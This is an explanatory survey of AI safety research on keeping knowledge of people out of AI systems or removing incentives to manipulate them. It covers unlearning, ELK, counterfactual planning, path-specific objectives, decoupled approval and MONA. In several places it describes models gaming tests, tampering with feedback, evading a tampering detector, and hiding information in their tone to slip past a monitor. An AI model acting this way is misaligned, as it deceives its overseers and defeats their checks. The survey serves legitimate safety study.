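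Christiano contrasted an "intended policy", which is to answer honestly to the best of the system's ability, with an "instrumental policy", which is to say whatever scores well, for example by predicting what a human would say. The two policies give the same answers wherever people are right, so training may not distinguish them. Suppose the genie's model of polymers implies that a seal will crack in its sixth year, but every test the engineer can run looks good. Asked whether the seal will last ten years, a system with the intended policy would say no, while one with the instrumental policy would say yes because that is what the engineer would say.

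He gave two reasons why training might produce the instrumental policy. First, matching people's mistakes can score better than telling the truth, an advantage Cotra later described. Second, a system that already predicts people for its main task can reuse that machinery to answer questions, but it may have to build new machinery to translate its own knowledge into human language.

An example with invented numbers shows how withholding information about people could help. Suppose training favours whichever policy needs less new machinery. Honest translation needs 50 units. A model of how people answer needs 60 units, plus 5 more to connect it to the question-answering part. If the system already has that model, copying people's answers needs only 5 new units, so training favours copying. If it has no information about people, copying needs 65, so training favours honest translation.

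In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, Christiano accepted that complete ignorance would remove the problem of reuse. He doubted that anyone could achieve it, because the system will observe things people have made that reveal how people reason and which concepts they find natural. A pump catalogue, for example, sorts parts by what buyers want to do with them. In the example above, the system would need to learn only slightly more than a quarter of the human model for copying to become easier than honesty again. The same knowledge might not make honest answering any easier. Christiano thought that moderate leaks might be harmless but would make him "quite uncomfortable".

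Hiding information does nothing to block a second route to the instrumental policy. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* considers an AI whose concepts differ from ours, so that it has to translate before it can answer. The simplest translation may be to simulate what a camera would show and then work out what a person would conclude from it. Suppose a seal leaks into a drain behind the test rig. The AI's own model includes the leak, but the simulated video shows a dry floor. A person would conclude from the video that the seal was holding, so the AI reports no leak.

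To translate this way, the system needs to know how people picture the world, and Christiano thought it could learn this from the training answers alone. Each answer shows how people divide up the world and what they infer from what they see. Ten thousand yes-or-no answers could carry up to 10,000 bits of this information, even if the developers had removed every other trace of people.

Developers could make the answers reveal less about how people think. A commenter on the earlier post observed that many sentences can correctly answer the same question, and that predicting which one a person would choose requires a fairly good understanding of how they think. The reply described a method that compares two answers and corrects the system only when one is clearly worse. Because this doesn't reward imitation, the system has less reason to learn anyone's turns of phrase. The comparisons would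 still reveal which answers people consider clearly worse, and the reply didn't claim that the method solved the problem.

Christiano's broadest objection was to "security through obscurity", or relying on an opponent's ignorance of how a system works. A design that is safe only while certain facts stay hidden becomes less safe as the machine gets better at inference. He was more hopeful about making the training process too complicated to predict by including other AI systems that could also grow more capable. He compared this to hiding a secret key rather than the details of a security protocol. Facts about people make poor keys because nobody can replace them once they leak, and everything people build provides clues to those facts.

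He preferred to look for methods that work even when an AI has a good model of people. But he didn't completely dismiss hiding information, because it defeats the particular arguments that had made honest answering look so hard. He might return to it if other approaches failed.

### Erasing what a network has learned

Builders could instead train a network on everything and remove its knowledge of people afterwards. The most mathematically precise method is linear concept erasure, which removes whatever a linear probe could read. Suppose a network's activations average +1 along some direction when a supervisor is trusting and −1 when she is wary. Erasure shifts the activations so that the two groups have the same average. In 2023 Nora Belrose and colleagues published LEACE, a formula that does this with the smallest possible average change to the activations. They proved that when the averages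 are equal, and only then, no linear probe can have a lower error than one that ignores the activations, on the measures normally used to fit probes.

The guarantee covers only linear probes. Suppose two activations are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and they match when the supervisor is trusting and differ when she is wary. Each activation averages zero in both cases, so the method erases nothing. Yet their product is +1 when she is trusting and −1 when she is wary. Neural networks can compute this product, or a close approximation, because each layer includes non-linear steps.

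The network can also infer the erased information again. Her old emails remain in the prompt, so a later layer may infer her attitude from them after an earlier layer has lost it. Belrose and colleagues dealt with this by erasing a concept at every layer. Erasing a model of minds this way could badly damage other abilities. If language models use the same mechanism for beliefs, fiction and counterfactuals, as the belief-tracking research suggests, removing it could leave a genie unable to reason about what would happen if a valve failed.

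Unlearning methods change the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, instead of its activations on each run. Developers collect examples of what the network should forget and what it should keep. In circuit breaking, one of the methods O'Brien and colleagues tested, further training pushes the activations for the first group away from their original directions and holds the others in place. This scrambles the network's processing of the unwanted subject. They compared circuit breaking with filtering:

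| What the researchers did to the model | Protection from filtering | Protection from circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Trained it further on unrelated encyclopedia text | Held | Soon failed |
| Trained it further on the removed subject | Largely held through 10,000 steps | Failed far sooner |
| Put the answer in the prompt | Failed | Held |
| Trained it further and put the answer in the prompt | Failed | Failed |

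The first row is the most worrying for a genie. Training the model on encyclopedia articles rapidly made circuit breaking ineffective, even though nobody was trying to restore the biology. A genie whose owners updated it with new data on pumps might likewise recover its model of people by accident. The usual explanation is that unlearning changes behaviour superficially and leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Using both methods gave better protection against several attacks, but no combination protected against further training together with an answer in the prompt.

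In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger devised a test of whether unlearning removes facts or just hides them. They retrained a network on some of the forgotten facts, then asked about others that nobody could infer from the first group. If the network answered correctly, it must have kept those facts all along. Retraining recovered 88% of the accuracy the network had before unlearning. An auditor could test a genie in the same way, by retraining it on how some people behave and asking about others. Suitable questions would be hard to find, however, because people are similar enough that even an ignorant system could infer a lot about one group from another.

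Unlearning also needs examples of what to keep, and these are harder to separate from what to forget when the subject is people rather than viruses. An email in which the engineer complains that a seal is "far too stiff" is evidence about both the seal and her. If developers include it among the examples to forget, they may damage the genie's knowledge of seals, but including it among the examples to keep protects what the genie has learned about her.

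### Confining knowledge to a removable part

A third approach is to prepare for the removal during training. In gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, developers set aside part of a network and label the training examples on the subject they want to remove. Training on a labelled example changes only the reserved part. Developers delete this part after training, which ideally removes the network's knowledge of the subject.

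The method can tolerate some missing labels, which is its main advantage over filtering. If a filter misses 1% of a billion documents about people, the network learns from 10 million of them. With routing, the reserved part may already predict much of an unlabelled document, leaving less error for the rest of the network to learn from.

In December 2025, Igor Shilov and colleagues tested an improved version by removing biology from a model they had trained on Wikipedia. When some of the labels were wrong, this version achieved a better trade-off between forgetting biology and keeping everything else than filtering did. Further training eventually restored the biology, but it took seven times as many steps as it did after a standard unlearning method. The model was tiny by current standards.

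Nobody seems to have tried this with knowledge of people, and labelling would again be difficult. Biology takes up a limited share of Wikipedia, but much of the encyclopedia describes what people did and why. If developers labelled all of that, the reserved part would learn most of history and much of science. If they labelled only explicit statements about beliefs and feelings, the rest of the network could learn to predict people from accounts of their actions, and it would keep that ability after the reserved part was deleted.

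### The adversary game

The methods described so far try to remove knowledge of a subject and then test whether any remains. Developers could make the test part of the training. One version begins with a rule, described in *Policy restrictions and secret keeping AI*, that an AI's actions must carry no information about a chosen secret, even if the AI has seen it. For example, an AI that watched someone type a secret password would still not use it. The post suggests that the secret could also be human psychology, which would produce an AI that can't brainwash people.

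The secret can be the supervisor's attitude, trusting or wary. After seeing one past answer, an ordinary machine would choose plan A if she had approved and plan B if she had refused, for an expected payoff of 6.5. A secret-keeping machine has to choose A equally often with either kind of supervisor. The ordinary machine's policy breaks this rule, because it chooses A 90% of the time with a trusting supervisor and 30% of the time with a wary one. The secret-keeping machine does best by always choosing A, for an expected payoff of 6.

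This rule can forbid too much. The post imagines a burglar who tries the combinations of a door lock in order and gives up halfway. Whether he gets in depends on the combination, so the AI can't even react to his presence. The rule can also permit too much. Suppose the machine flips a coin in public and writes "yes" if the coin shows heads and the supervisor is trusting, or if it shows tails and she is wary, and "no" otherwise. The word alone reveals nothing about her attitude, since "yes" has a probability of one half either way, but anyone who saw the coin can work out her attitude. The post proposes a stricter rule that would cover this trick, and notes that an AI able to rewrite itself would probably drop the restriction.

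A reader suggested this kind of design in a comment on Christiano's post on hiding information, and a reply in the same discussion described how training might enforce it. A second model, the adversary, would try to extract the forbidden facts from the first model's internal states, and developers would train the first model to make the adversary fail.

The reply also pointed out that the method works only if the adversary doesn't already know the facts. Suppose half of all users are trusting and the adversary has to guess which. It would be right 50% of the time by chance, so a score of 80% shows that the model's internal states contain information about individual users. Now suppose the question is whether people usually become suspicious after someone lies to them. The adversary will soon learn to answer yes whatever states it sees, so the developers can't use its success to tell whether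 the model has that knowledge.

In theory, developers could get round this by repeating the training process in many worlds where human psychology was different and checking whether the model's states varied with it, but they have only one world. They could instead give the adversary too little time or computing power to learn the facts for itself, but then the model might store them in a form that the adversary was too weak to read.

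Something similar has happened even with facts that do vary between people. In 2018 Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg trained networks to process text without revealing the writer's demographic traits to an adversary. The adversary's accuracy fell to chance during training, but the networks had learned to hide the traits only from that adversary. A new classifier, trained afterwards on the same internal states, did substantially better than chance.

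The game is therefore better suited to hiding facts about individuals than to hiding general psychology. It might stop a genie from keeping a profile of the engineer. But the experiments with political conversations suggest that general skill contributes more to persuasion than personal profiles do, and the game would leave that skill intact.

### Penalising a module that predicts beliefs

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, discusses how to get an AI to reveal what it knows. Its example is an AI that predicts what will happen and might show people a future that looks good but is bad, because someone has tampered with the sensors. Developers add a second module, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions. In one scenario, it is asked whether a diamond is still in its room. The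 reporter might be a "direct translator", which conveys what the predictor knows, or a "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the camera would believe. If thieves take the diamond and hack the camera to hide the theft, only the direct translator will report that the diamond is gone.

ARC then offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. Some relied on the idea that a human simulator must contain a description of how people think, so its inner workings should help another AI predict people. Developers could train a second model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations and penalise the reporter when the second model succeeds. They could also measure how much they would have to change the reporter to make it predict people well.

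An honest reporter also gives the same answers as people whenever people are right, so the test has to separate predicting people from answering well. One option is to use questions that people are unsure about, which are not in the training data. Another is to predict people's estimates of their own uncertainty.

ARC gave this idea only an honourable mention, because a reporter could contain a disguised human simulator. For any reporter there is a more complicated version that gives the same answers but is no use for anything else, much as a programmer can scramble software so that it still runs but nobody can adapt it. In the earlier example, connecting an existing human model took 5 units and honest translation took 50, so training could use up to 45 more units to disguise the human model before honest translation took fewer. The penalty would then favour disguised simulators over plain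 ones without making honesty any more likely. ARC looks for any plausible case in which a method fails, so the counterexample doesn't show that real training would produce such a disguise.

Other contestants proposed rewarding the reporter for being useful to a second AI, for example one that tries to guess the predictor's internal state. A direct translator should do well because it passes on real information. But a human simulator could also do well by hiding information in its choice of words or in its answers to questions that people can't check, which is called steganography. Developers can reduce this by restricting the wording and requiring answers to be consistent with one another, but some details will remain that no observation settles, such as, in ARC's extreme example, what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

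Another group of proposals came closest to withholding knowledge about people. Developers would compress the predictor's state before the reporter saw it, keeping enough to answer many questions but too little to work out what a person would believe. ARC objected that the most efficient compression might itself rely on a human simulator. The compressor could predict which possible worlds a person would consider, keep only the distinctions that matter to their answers, and discard the rest, including whatever would have exposed the hacked camera. ARC wasn't sure such a compressor would be practical to compute, and expected the best one to translate honestly in some places and imitate people in others.

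## Removing the incentive and leaving the knowledge

Keeping knowledge about people out of a machine gets harder as the machine gets better at inference. Builders could instead leave the knowledge in place and design the machine's objective so that it gains nothing by using that knowledge in certain ways. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues called the general approach "averting instrumental incentives" in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016). Nearly any goal gives a capable system reasons to acquire resources, keep itself running and stop people from changing its goal, and deceiving its operators can help with all three. Taylor and colleagues wanted designs that lack such incentives however capable the system becomes. They considered a method unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system not knowing a fact it could discover. Yudkowsky's behaviourist genie would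 struggle to meet that standard.

Simple changes to the reward tend to shift the incentive rather than remove it. A machine rewarded for shutting down when people want it to has an incentive to make them want it to. Taylor and colleagues set three requirements for a machine whose operators can change its goal. It should have no incentive to cause or prevent the change, an incentive to keep the change possible, and reasonable beliefs about how its actions affect the change. They knew of no design that met all three. The third requirement conflicts with behaviourism, because the machine may need to understand how its operators decide.

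### A payoff that ignores the supervisor's answer

The choice between plans A and B shows how knowledge can lose its value to a machine that still has it. Plan A yields 10 only if the supervisor approves, while plan B yields 5 regardless. Knowing whether the supervisor was trusting or wary raised the machine's expected payoff from 6 to 7.

Now suppose the builders make the machine calculate its payoff as though she always had a 60% chance of approving. Plan A then scores 6 and plan B scores 5 whatever her attitude, so the machine always chooses A. It may have information that she is wary, but the value of that information is zero because it doesn't affect the choice. The machine also gains nothing by persuading her, since a more persuasive report wouldn't change the 60%.

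The builders have to choose the fixed value carefully, as the real results show:

| How the machine treats her approval | Real payoff if B is worth 5 | Real payoff if B is worth 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses her true chance, knowing her attitude | 7 | 8 |
| Fixes the chance at 60% | 6 | 7 |
| Assumes she will approve | 6 | 6 |

When B is worth 7, a machine that assumes approval still chooses A, because it expects 10 from A, and it does worse than a machine given only her average. Even with the best fixed value, the first machine does no better on this decision than the second. But unlike a behaviourist genie, the first machine can still use its knowledge of her for other decisions, such as when to telephone her.

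### Planning in an altered world

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) described a general way to build such machines. The machine first learns as accurate a model of its surroundings as possible. Before each action, it uses this model to construct a "planning world", which its designers have deliberately made inaccurate in some respect. It works out the best action in the planning world, then performs that action in the real one. In the supervisor's case, the planning world would be accurate except that a weighted coin would determine her answers.

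One of Holtman's examples is a machine with a terminal through which people can correct its reward function. The function initially counts paperclips, and the machine has two possible actions. The first makes 10 paperclips. The second makes none but uses the terminal to enter a new function that gives a reward of 1 followed by 10,000 zeros at every step. An ordinary planner adds up its future rewards, scoring each step with whatever function the terminal will hold at that step, so it chooses to tamper. If people were guarding the terminal, it would start a fight with them even if it had only a 1% chance of winning.

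Holtman's planner scores every future step with the reward function that the terminal holds now. Tampering with the terminal therefore has no benefit in the first step or later, so the machine makes paperclips instead. People can still correct the machine, because once they actually change the function, it builds its next planning world around the new one.

This removes any direct gain from controlling the terminal's signal, but the machine might still take the terminal apart for scrap metal. Holtman suggests putting it far from the factory and supplying easier-to-get metal nearby.

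Incentives that depend on people's behaviour are harder to remove. In a related design, the machine plans as though its emergency stop button did nothing, so it has no direct reason to guard the button. But the button still affects how people respond to threats. If the machine evaluates a plan to threaten people into making paperclips, and its model of people is accurate, it will predict that the threat works better when they can't reach the button. It then has a reason to block their access first.

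Altering the planning world can also change how the people modelled in it behave. Holtman refers to earlier simulations in which these people attack the machine because their terminal doesn't work. A realistically modelled supervisor might likewise react badly if she found that her refusals had become random, and the machine would then plan for anger that the real supervisor doesn't feel.

Such models also don't address mindcrime. Holtman notes that the simulated people in a planning world might become accurate enough for designers to have moral obligations towards them, but sets the question aside. The other methods in this family don't address it either, because a machine can simulate someone in detail even if it has nothing to gain by influencing her.

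### Leaving out effects that run through minds

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt took a more selective approach in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. Someone's political beliefs might be an example. An agent is allowed to affect delicate things as a side effect but should not use them as a means to its goal.

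Let U(a, z) be the payoff from action a when the delicate part of the world is in state z, and let Z(a) be the state that follows from that action. An ordinary agent chooses a to maximise U(a, Z(a)). With a path-specific objective, the designers pick a default action d, and the agent chooses a to maximise U(a, Z(d)). The agent is then rewarded for all the effects of its action except those that come from changing the delicate state.

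In the earlier example, a glossy report raised a wary supervisor's chance of approving from 0.3 to 0.6. An ordinary machine that correctly models her as wary would send plan A with a glossy report, for an expected value of 6, which beats the 5 from plan B. If the builders treat her approval as delicate and make a plain report the default, the machine scores plan A at only 3 whichever report it sends, so it chooses B.

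However, knowing her attitude is as useful to the machine as before, because it still chooses A if she is trusting and B if she is wary. The path-specific objective removes the incentive to change her answer but keeps the incentive to predict it. Fixing approval at 60% for everyone removes both. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) tests for a control incentive by asking whether it would matter if the agent could choose its effect on one thing separately from all its other effects. Here it would not matter, but a machine without a control incentive may still have good reason to read her old emails to predict her answer.

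Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrated the difference with an agent that wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. An agent that plans as though the person will stay on the path takes the long one. If this second agent sometimes moves at random and accidentally knocks the person into the river, it then takes the short route, because it still responds to the actual delicate state, which here is the person's position.

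Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also tested the method on Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's simulated recommender. They treated users' preferences as delicate but let the system try to influence users' loyalty to the service. Three versions of the method slowed the change in preferences without meaningful loss of accuracy. None stopped it, because the simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, and even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat. The method keeps people safe only if unintended influence does little harm, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call stability and consider hard to prove.

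### Who decides which effects run through minds

Using a path-specific objective requires specifying which effects run through people's minds, and this may itself require a model of minds. Calculating Z(d) is part of the difficulty, because the machine has to predict how the supervisor would have answered a plain report she never received. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt list observing psychological states, such as beliefs, as one of the obstacles. Without further assumptions, experiments can establish the required quantities only for effects one step ahead, while a simulation can also establish them for later effects.

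Instead of simulating a default policy, designers can write a simple rule for how the delicate state usually changes, or hold that state at its present value. In the recommender experiment, these approximations did nearly as well as the simulation, so a detailed model of people may not always be necessary. But the experiment had only ten types of simulated user and ten types of article, and the experimenters could read the users' preferences directly as numbers.

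A person can also do the marking instead of the machine. An engineer can mark her own signature as delicate because she knows what a signature is, and the machine needs no theory of minds to apply the marking. This is an advantage over the behaviourist genie, which would have to recognise thoughts about people wherever they arose in its world model.

The weakness is the routes she fails to mark. Suppose plan A loses a point for every week its paperwork takes, and she deals with paperwork two weeks sooner after being flattered. If she marks only her signature, the machine can gain two points by flattering her, without affecting any approval. She could mark the paperwork too, but a machine that plans in the open world will keep finding routes that no one drew. If she marked everything that people influence, the machine would get no credit for most useful work.

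### Separating the action from the feedback

Designers of a system that learns from people's ratings may not have a causal diagram to edit. They can instead change the training procedure to remove the incentive to tamper with feedback, using a method called *decoupled approval*. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, which addresses the problem that an agent's action can corrupt the feedback on that same action. The agent draws two actions independently from its current policy, performs one and asks the supervisor about the other. Training then adjusts the policy using only the supervisor's opinion of the action the agent asked about.

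In a simple example, a machine can either work or flatter its supervisor. She rates work 1 and flattery 0, but flattery puts her in such a good mood that she adds 10 to her next rating. In ordinary training, working scores 1 and flattering scores 10, so the machine learns to flatter. With decoupling, if the machine flatters half the time, her good mood adds an average of 5 to each rating, whichever action she is asked to rate. Work then averages 6 and flattery 5, which preserves work's true one-point lead, so the machine learns to work.

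The general proof follows the same reasoning. Training changes the probability of each queried action in proportion to its rating. The effects of any part of the rating that is independent of the query cancel on average, because the probabilities must add up to one.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated three-dimensional world where agents collect apples for points. The agents received feedback through the distance between two blocks, which they could move. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback the agents saw differed from the true feedback by more than a set amount.

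| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary rewards through the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |

The decoupled agent in the table tampered no more often than one that had nothing to gain by it. Decoupling worked less well with a second learning algorithm, Q-learning, where it reduced tampering from 26% of episodes to 12%. The penalty, by contrast, left the incentive in place and was meant to outweigh it. The detector had caught nearly all the tampering by an earlier agent, but the new agent learned to escape detection by moving the blocks a little at a time.

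The proof assumes that tampering shifts all ratings equally, which may often be false when people give the ratings. An essay on the benefits of flattery, for example, could raise the supervisor's rating of flattery by 10 without changing her rating of work. If the machine sends the essay half the time, flattery averages 5 against 1 for work, and decoupling no longer helps. If it sends the essay only 5% of the time, flattery averages 0.5 and work still rates higher. Uesato and colleagues suspected that their method might still work in such cases if the self-promoting actions are rare enough, but didn't prove it.

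They also assumed that the supervisor's approval is accurate, and in the experiments that approval came from a network that had already learned the task from true rewards. Decoupling prevents the machine's actions from influencing her judgement, but it gives the machine no reason to ignore the mistakes she would have made anyway.

### Approval one step at a time

A machine can also prepare the ground for later approval by doing something now that makes the supervisor easier to please next week. Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA, is meant to remove that incentive. As Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe it, ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise the immediate reward plus everything the agent expects to earn later. MONA replaces the second part with an overseer's judgement, made in advance, of how useful the action will be:

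- Ordinary training: reward now + expected future rewards
- MONA: reward now + overseer's approval now

A MONA agent can still learn to take steps whose benefits come much later, but only if the overseer can see why those steps should help. Suppose only plan A is available, and getting it approved next week is worth 10 points. Sending the wary supervisor a friendly note takes 1 point of effort and raises the chance of approval from 0.3 to 0.6. An ordinary agent sends the note because doing so raises its expected score from 3 to 5. A MONA agent gets no credit for next week's approval, so sending the note lowers its expected score from 0 to −1. It sends nothing unless the overseer thinks the note is worthwhile in itself.

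Farquhar and colleagues used the same kind of incentive diagram that applied to the supervisor to prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its current reward and approval but no incentive to control later ones. They then compared the two methods in three settings, two of which used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model.

In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for writing correct tests, but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

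The loan experiment is closer to the case of a machine that has knowledge about people and must not use it. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten version alone whether to accept it. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide the information in its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. It scored higher than should have been possible without information about nationality, and it almost never triggered the monitor.

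The MONA model was also given nationality in the first step, but passing it on did not raise its reward for that step. Its score settled near the best possible without using nationality. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its performance stayed about the same, while the other model's fell sharply.

The third setting was a small grid where an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera ends the task. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and score with both, but the MONA agent did not. When the approval was less accurate, agents needed to look further ahead to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, some planning distance produced good behaviour without cheating.

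These results come from two-step tasks for language models and longer plans in a toy world, so they don't show that the method would restrain a system planning over months. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because an agent that learns only from approval will miss good strategies that its overseers don't understand. Their example is a move that DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts took for a blunder until they saw how well it worked.

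### The approver as a new subject to model

A machine still has a reason to model an approver who scores each of its steps. Choosing between plans A and B takes one step, so if the reward depends on the supervisor's real answer, knowing her attitude helps the machine exactly as much under MONA as under ordinary training. Likewise, with the judge who is mistaken about a few questions, matching her mistakes still scores higher than telling the truth, and there are no later steps for MONA to remove.

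Farquhar and colleagues accept this. Under their theorem, the agent still has an incentive to make a human rater believe that an action will turn out well, and they say that MONA can't eliminate flattery. They argue that single-step deception is usually easier to detect, and that designers should make each step the largest unit they can evaluate accurately. For a sealing material, that might mean approving one change to the recipe at a time. Smaller steps help an engineer who struggles to keep track of a long plan, but they help much less if she has a consistent blind spot, such as trusting any polymer with a familiar name, because it affects her judgement of every step.

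Showing the approver what happened after each action, to correct her judgement, can restore the incentive to cheat. In the loan setting, the researchers tried something similar by letting a frozen copy of the model finish each task and using the outcome as the approval for the first step. The model being trained soon learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of its summaries, and the cheating returned. The approver therefore has to judge each action by how good it looks in advance. Her beliefs are then the machine's only guide to the distant future, which makes them valuable to predict.

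Designers can make modelling the approver less useful to the agent by changing who or what gives approval. Farquhar and colleagues allow hand-written rules, prediction markets or whole research projects in place of one person's opinion. A rule that rejects any polymer above a published toxicity limit has no attitude for the agent to discover, but it also has no foresight beyond what its writer put in. Letting the agent explain its ideas before a human approver scores them would give the approver more information, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that this can make single-step cheating more likely.

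If the engineer approves each step in training, she also can no longer audit the finished seal independently. The auditor would have to be someone whose judgements the machine has never learned from.

### When the objective is misbuilt

If the builders make a mistake in the objective, the machine can still use what it knows about people. In the fixed-approval design, one wrong variable could make the machine use its prediction of the supervisor's answer instead of the constant 60%, and it would immediately start tailoring its reports to her. A machine that knew nothing about her would have to learn from her answers first, which would give its builders some time to notice the mistake.

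Taylor and colleagues saw a similar weakness in machines that are uncertain about their goal and learn it from people. Such a machine has reason to treat its operators carefully while it is uncertain. But if it wrongly became confident that people value only the sensation of pleasure, it might acquire as many resources as it could to put everyone on opiates. The old incentives would return immediately, and the machine would still have everything it had learned about people.

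In the frozen-copy experiment, using outcomes to improve the approval seemed sensible but undid the protection, which suggests that mistakes of this kind can be hard to recognise. In one loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. This mistake turned out to be harmless. The ordinarily trained model still hid the information in its tone, probably because it already tended not to mention nationality before this training began.

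That accident also shows that the objective is only one influence on what a trained network does. Farquhar and colleagues point out that MONA removes the incentive reinforcement learning creates for multi-step cheating, but doesn't guarantee that a model won't cheat for some other reason, such as a "character" it acquired elsewhere in training. A language model can already tell a wary reader from a trusting one before this training begins. If it has also learned to write differently to each, an objective that doesn't reward the habit creates no pressure to strengthen it, and perhaps none to remove it.

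## Serving people without modelling them

Even if builders could keep models of people out of a machine and make the restriction last, they would still need to find useful work for it. The pump seal is a fairly easy case, because the engineer can write most of what she wants on one page. *Thoughts on Human Models* lists four difficulties in putting such machines to work.

### Four difficulties

One difficulty is finding a use for the machine. A system that learns from human preferences can learn what behaviour is useful. Without those preferences, people have to turn what they want into a precise task that doesn't depend on human judgement. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even if people managed this for something very hard, such as proving theorems or building objects atom by atom, they would still have to work out how to use the results to make the future better. Giving everyone access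 to the machine might not achieve this, because nothing would direct its power towards what people value.

The task itself also gives a genie information about people. The designers of a transit system have to specify something about its passengers, if only how far they will walk to a stop. In 2019 Shah and colleagues showed in simple simulations that a machine can infer people's preferences from the state of their environment. If a vase stands unbroken in the middle of a room that someone has used for months, that person has probably been walking around it, and so probably wants it intact. A factory contains thousands of clues like this, and a genie that works there can't avoid seeing them.

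A machine that doesn't grasp what people mean depends on them to say everything that matters. Suppose the engineer's specification leaves out five requirements, such as low fumes, and half of all designs meet each one, independently of the others. Then only one in 32 of the designs that meet the written specification will be acceptable. A machine that could guess four of the five would raise this to one in two. Kumar and Garrabrant note that, for this reason, researchers have moved towards vaguer instructions that leave the machine to work out the details. That seems to require modelling people.

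Finally, systems that model people may perform better. To automate part of human thinking, such as an editor's judgement, developers have to reproduce it, and the editor's preferences may be hard to separate from that judgement. A developer who copies both will probably have a better product than one who tries to leave the preferences out.

Kumar and Garrabrant mentioned some safety methods that need no human model, including limits on side effects, safe interruption and confinement. They conceded that limits on side effects make the most sense for a machine acting directly in the world, which will probably have to model people anyway. In his reply to their essay, Shah went further. He thought these methods seemed independent of human models only because they concern safety, and that making the machine useful would reintroduce human models. He made a partial exception for tools with formal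 specifications, though he expected a limit to how useful they could be.

### Counting what the machine must be told

Shah also made a more general argument from information. One bit halves the number of possibilities, so picking one behaviour out of a million takes about 20 bits. A machine could behave in vastly more than a million ways, and its users want very few of them. According to Shah, the most useful systems will be those that obtain the most bits about what people want and interpret them correctly. But a system with a good idea of what people want already understands them very well, whether or not anything in it is labelled as a human model. Builders who want to avoid the dangers of human models therefore have to give the system fewer bits, which makes it less useful.

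The engineer's five missing requirements amount to five bits. She can supply them by looking through the machine's designs until she finds one she likes, which would take 32 designs on average. If the machine doesn't learn from her choices, the information stays in her head. With 20 missing requirements, she would have to look through about a million designs. So people can fill the gaps this way only if they can state nearly everything that matters.

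Some bits about the desired behaviour are more dangerous than others, but Shah treats them all alike in his argument. The requirement that a material withstand brine at 90 degrees for ten years rules out nearly every polymer, so it carries many bits about what the engineer wants, although it would hardly help a machine predict which reports she will believe. A useful machine does need a lot of information from people, but for some tasks they can provide it in a form that reveals little about how they think.

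Shah accepted that people could probably build AI systems without human models. He doubted that this would matter, because someone else would build more useful systems that had such models. He saw two exceptions. The world might coordinate strongly enough to forbid the more useful systems, or one developer might get so far ahead that it could use a restricted machine to stop everyone else. In the second case, the machine would have to help carry out a plan without considering how society would respond. People would have to devise the plan themselves and use the machine to gain some narrow power, such as a new technology. Shah thought this would be particularly hard, though he said his view was mostly intuition.

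Christiano doubts that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety, because doing so would require similar conditions. He wrote that all reasonable approaches to controlling AI would have to fail, and either the world would have to become very well coordinated or a very well-coordinated group would have to take over the world. These conditions may be more likely to occur together than they seem, because repeated failures to control AI would give people a reason to coordinate.

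The loss of efficacy also depends on the task. In the earlier choice between two plans, a record of ten past answers was nearly as good as knowing the supervisor's attitude. A company that needs a better polymer might lose little by using a behaviourist genie, while one that needs to sell the polymer could lose most of its customers to a competitor with a more persuasive machine. Christiano's objection is therefore strongest against a behaviourist version of a general assistant. Arbital claims only that skill with material objects and technology would be enough for some kinds of "pivotal achievement", an act that decisively improves the world's position. A machine built for one such act wouldn't have to compete for customers, but its builders would still have to hold off everyone else until it had finished.

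### Machines that learn what people want

The opposite approach bases safety on the machine's model of people. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues described a game in which a person and a machine share a reward, but only the person knows what earns it. Researchers now call such games assistance games. Russell developed the idea in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, where he proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what they are and learn about them from what people do.

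Hadfield-Menell and colleagues later showed in "The Off-Switch Game" that the uncertainty gives the machine a reason to let people stop it. Suppose the genie has chosen a polymer that is worth 10 to the engineer if its fumes don't bother her and −20 if they do. It can go ahead at once, or it can wait and give her the chance to stop it. If she stops it, the result is worth 0.

| How sure the machine is that the polymer suits her | Value of going ahead | Value of waiting, if she never makes mistakes | Value of waiting, if she decides wrongly 10% of the time |
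|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 5.7 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

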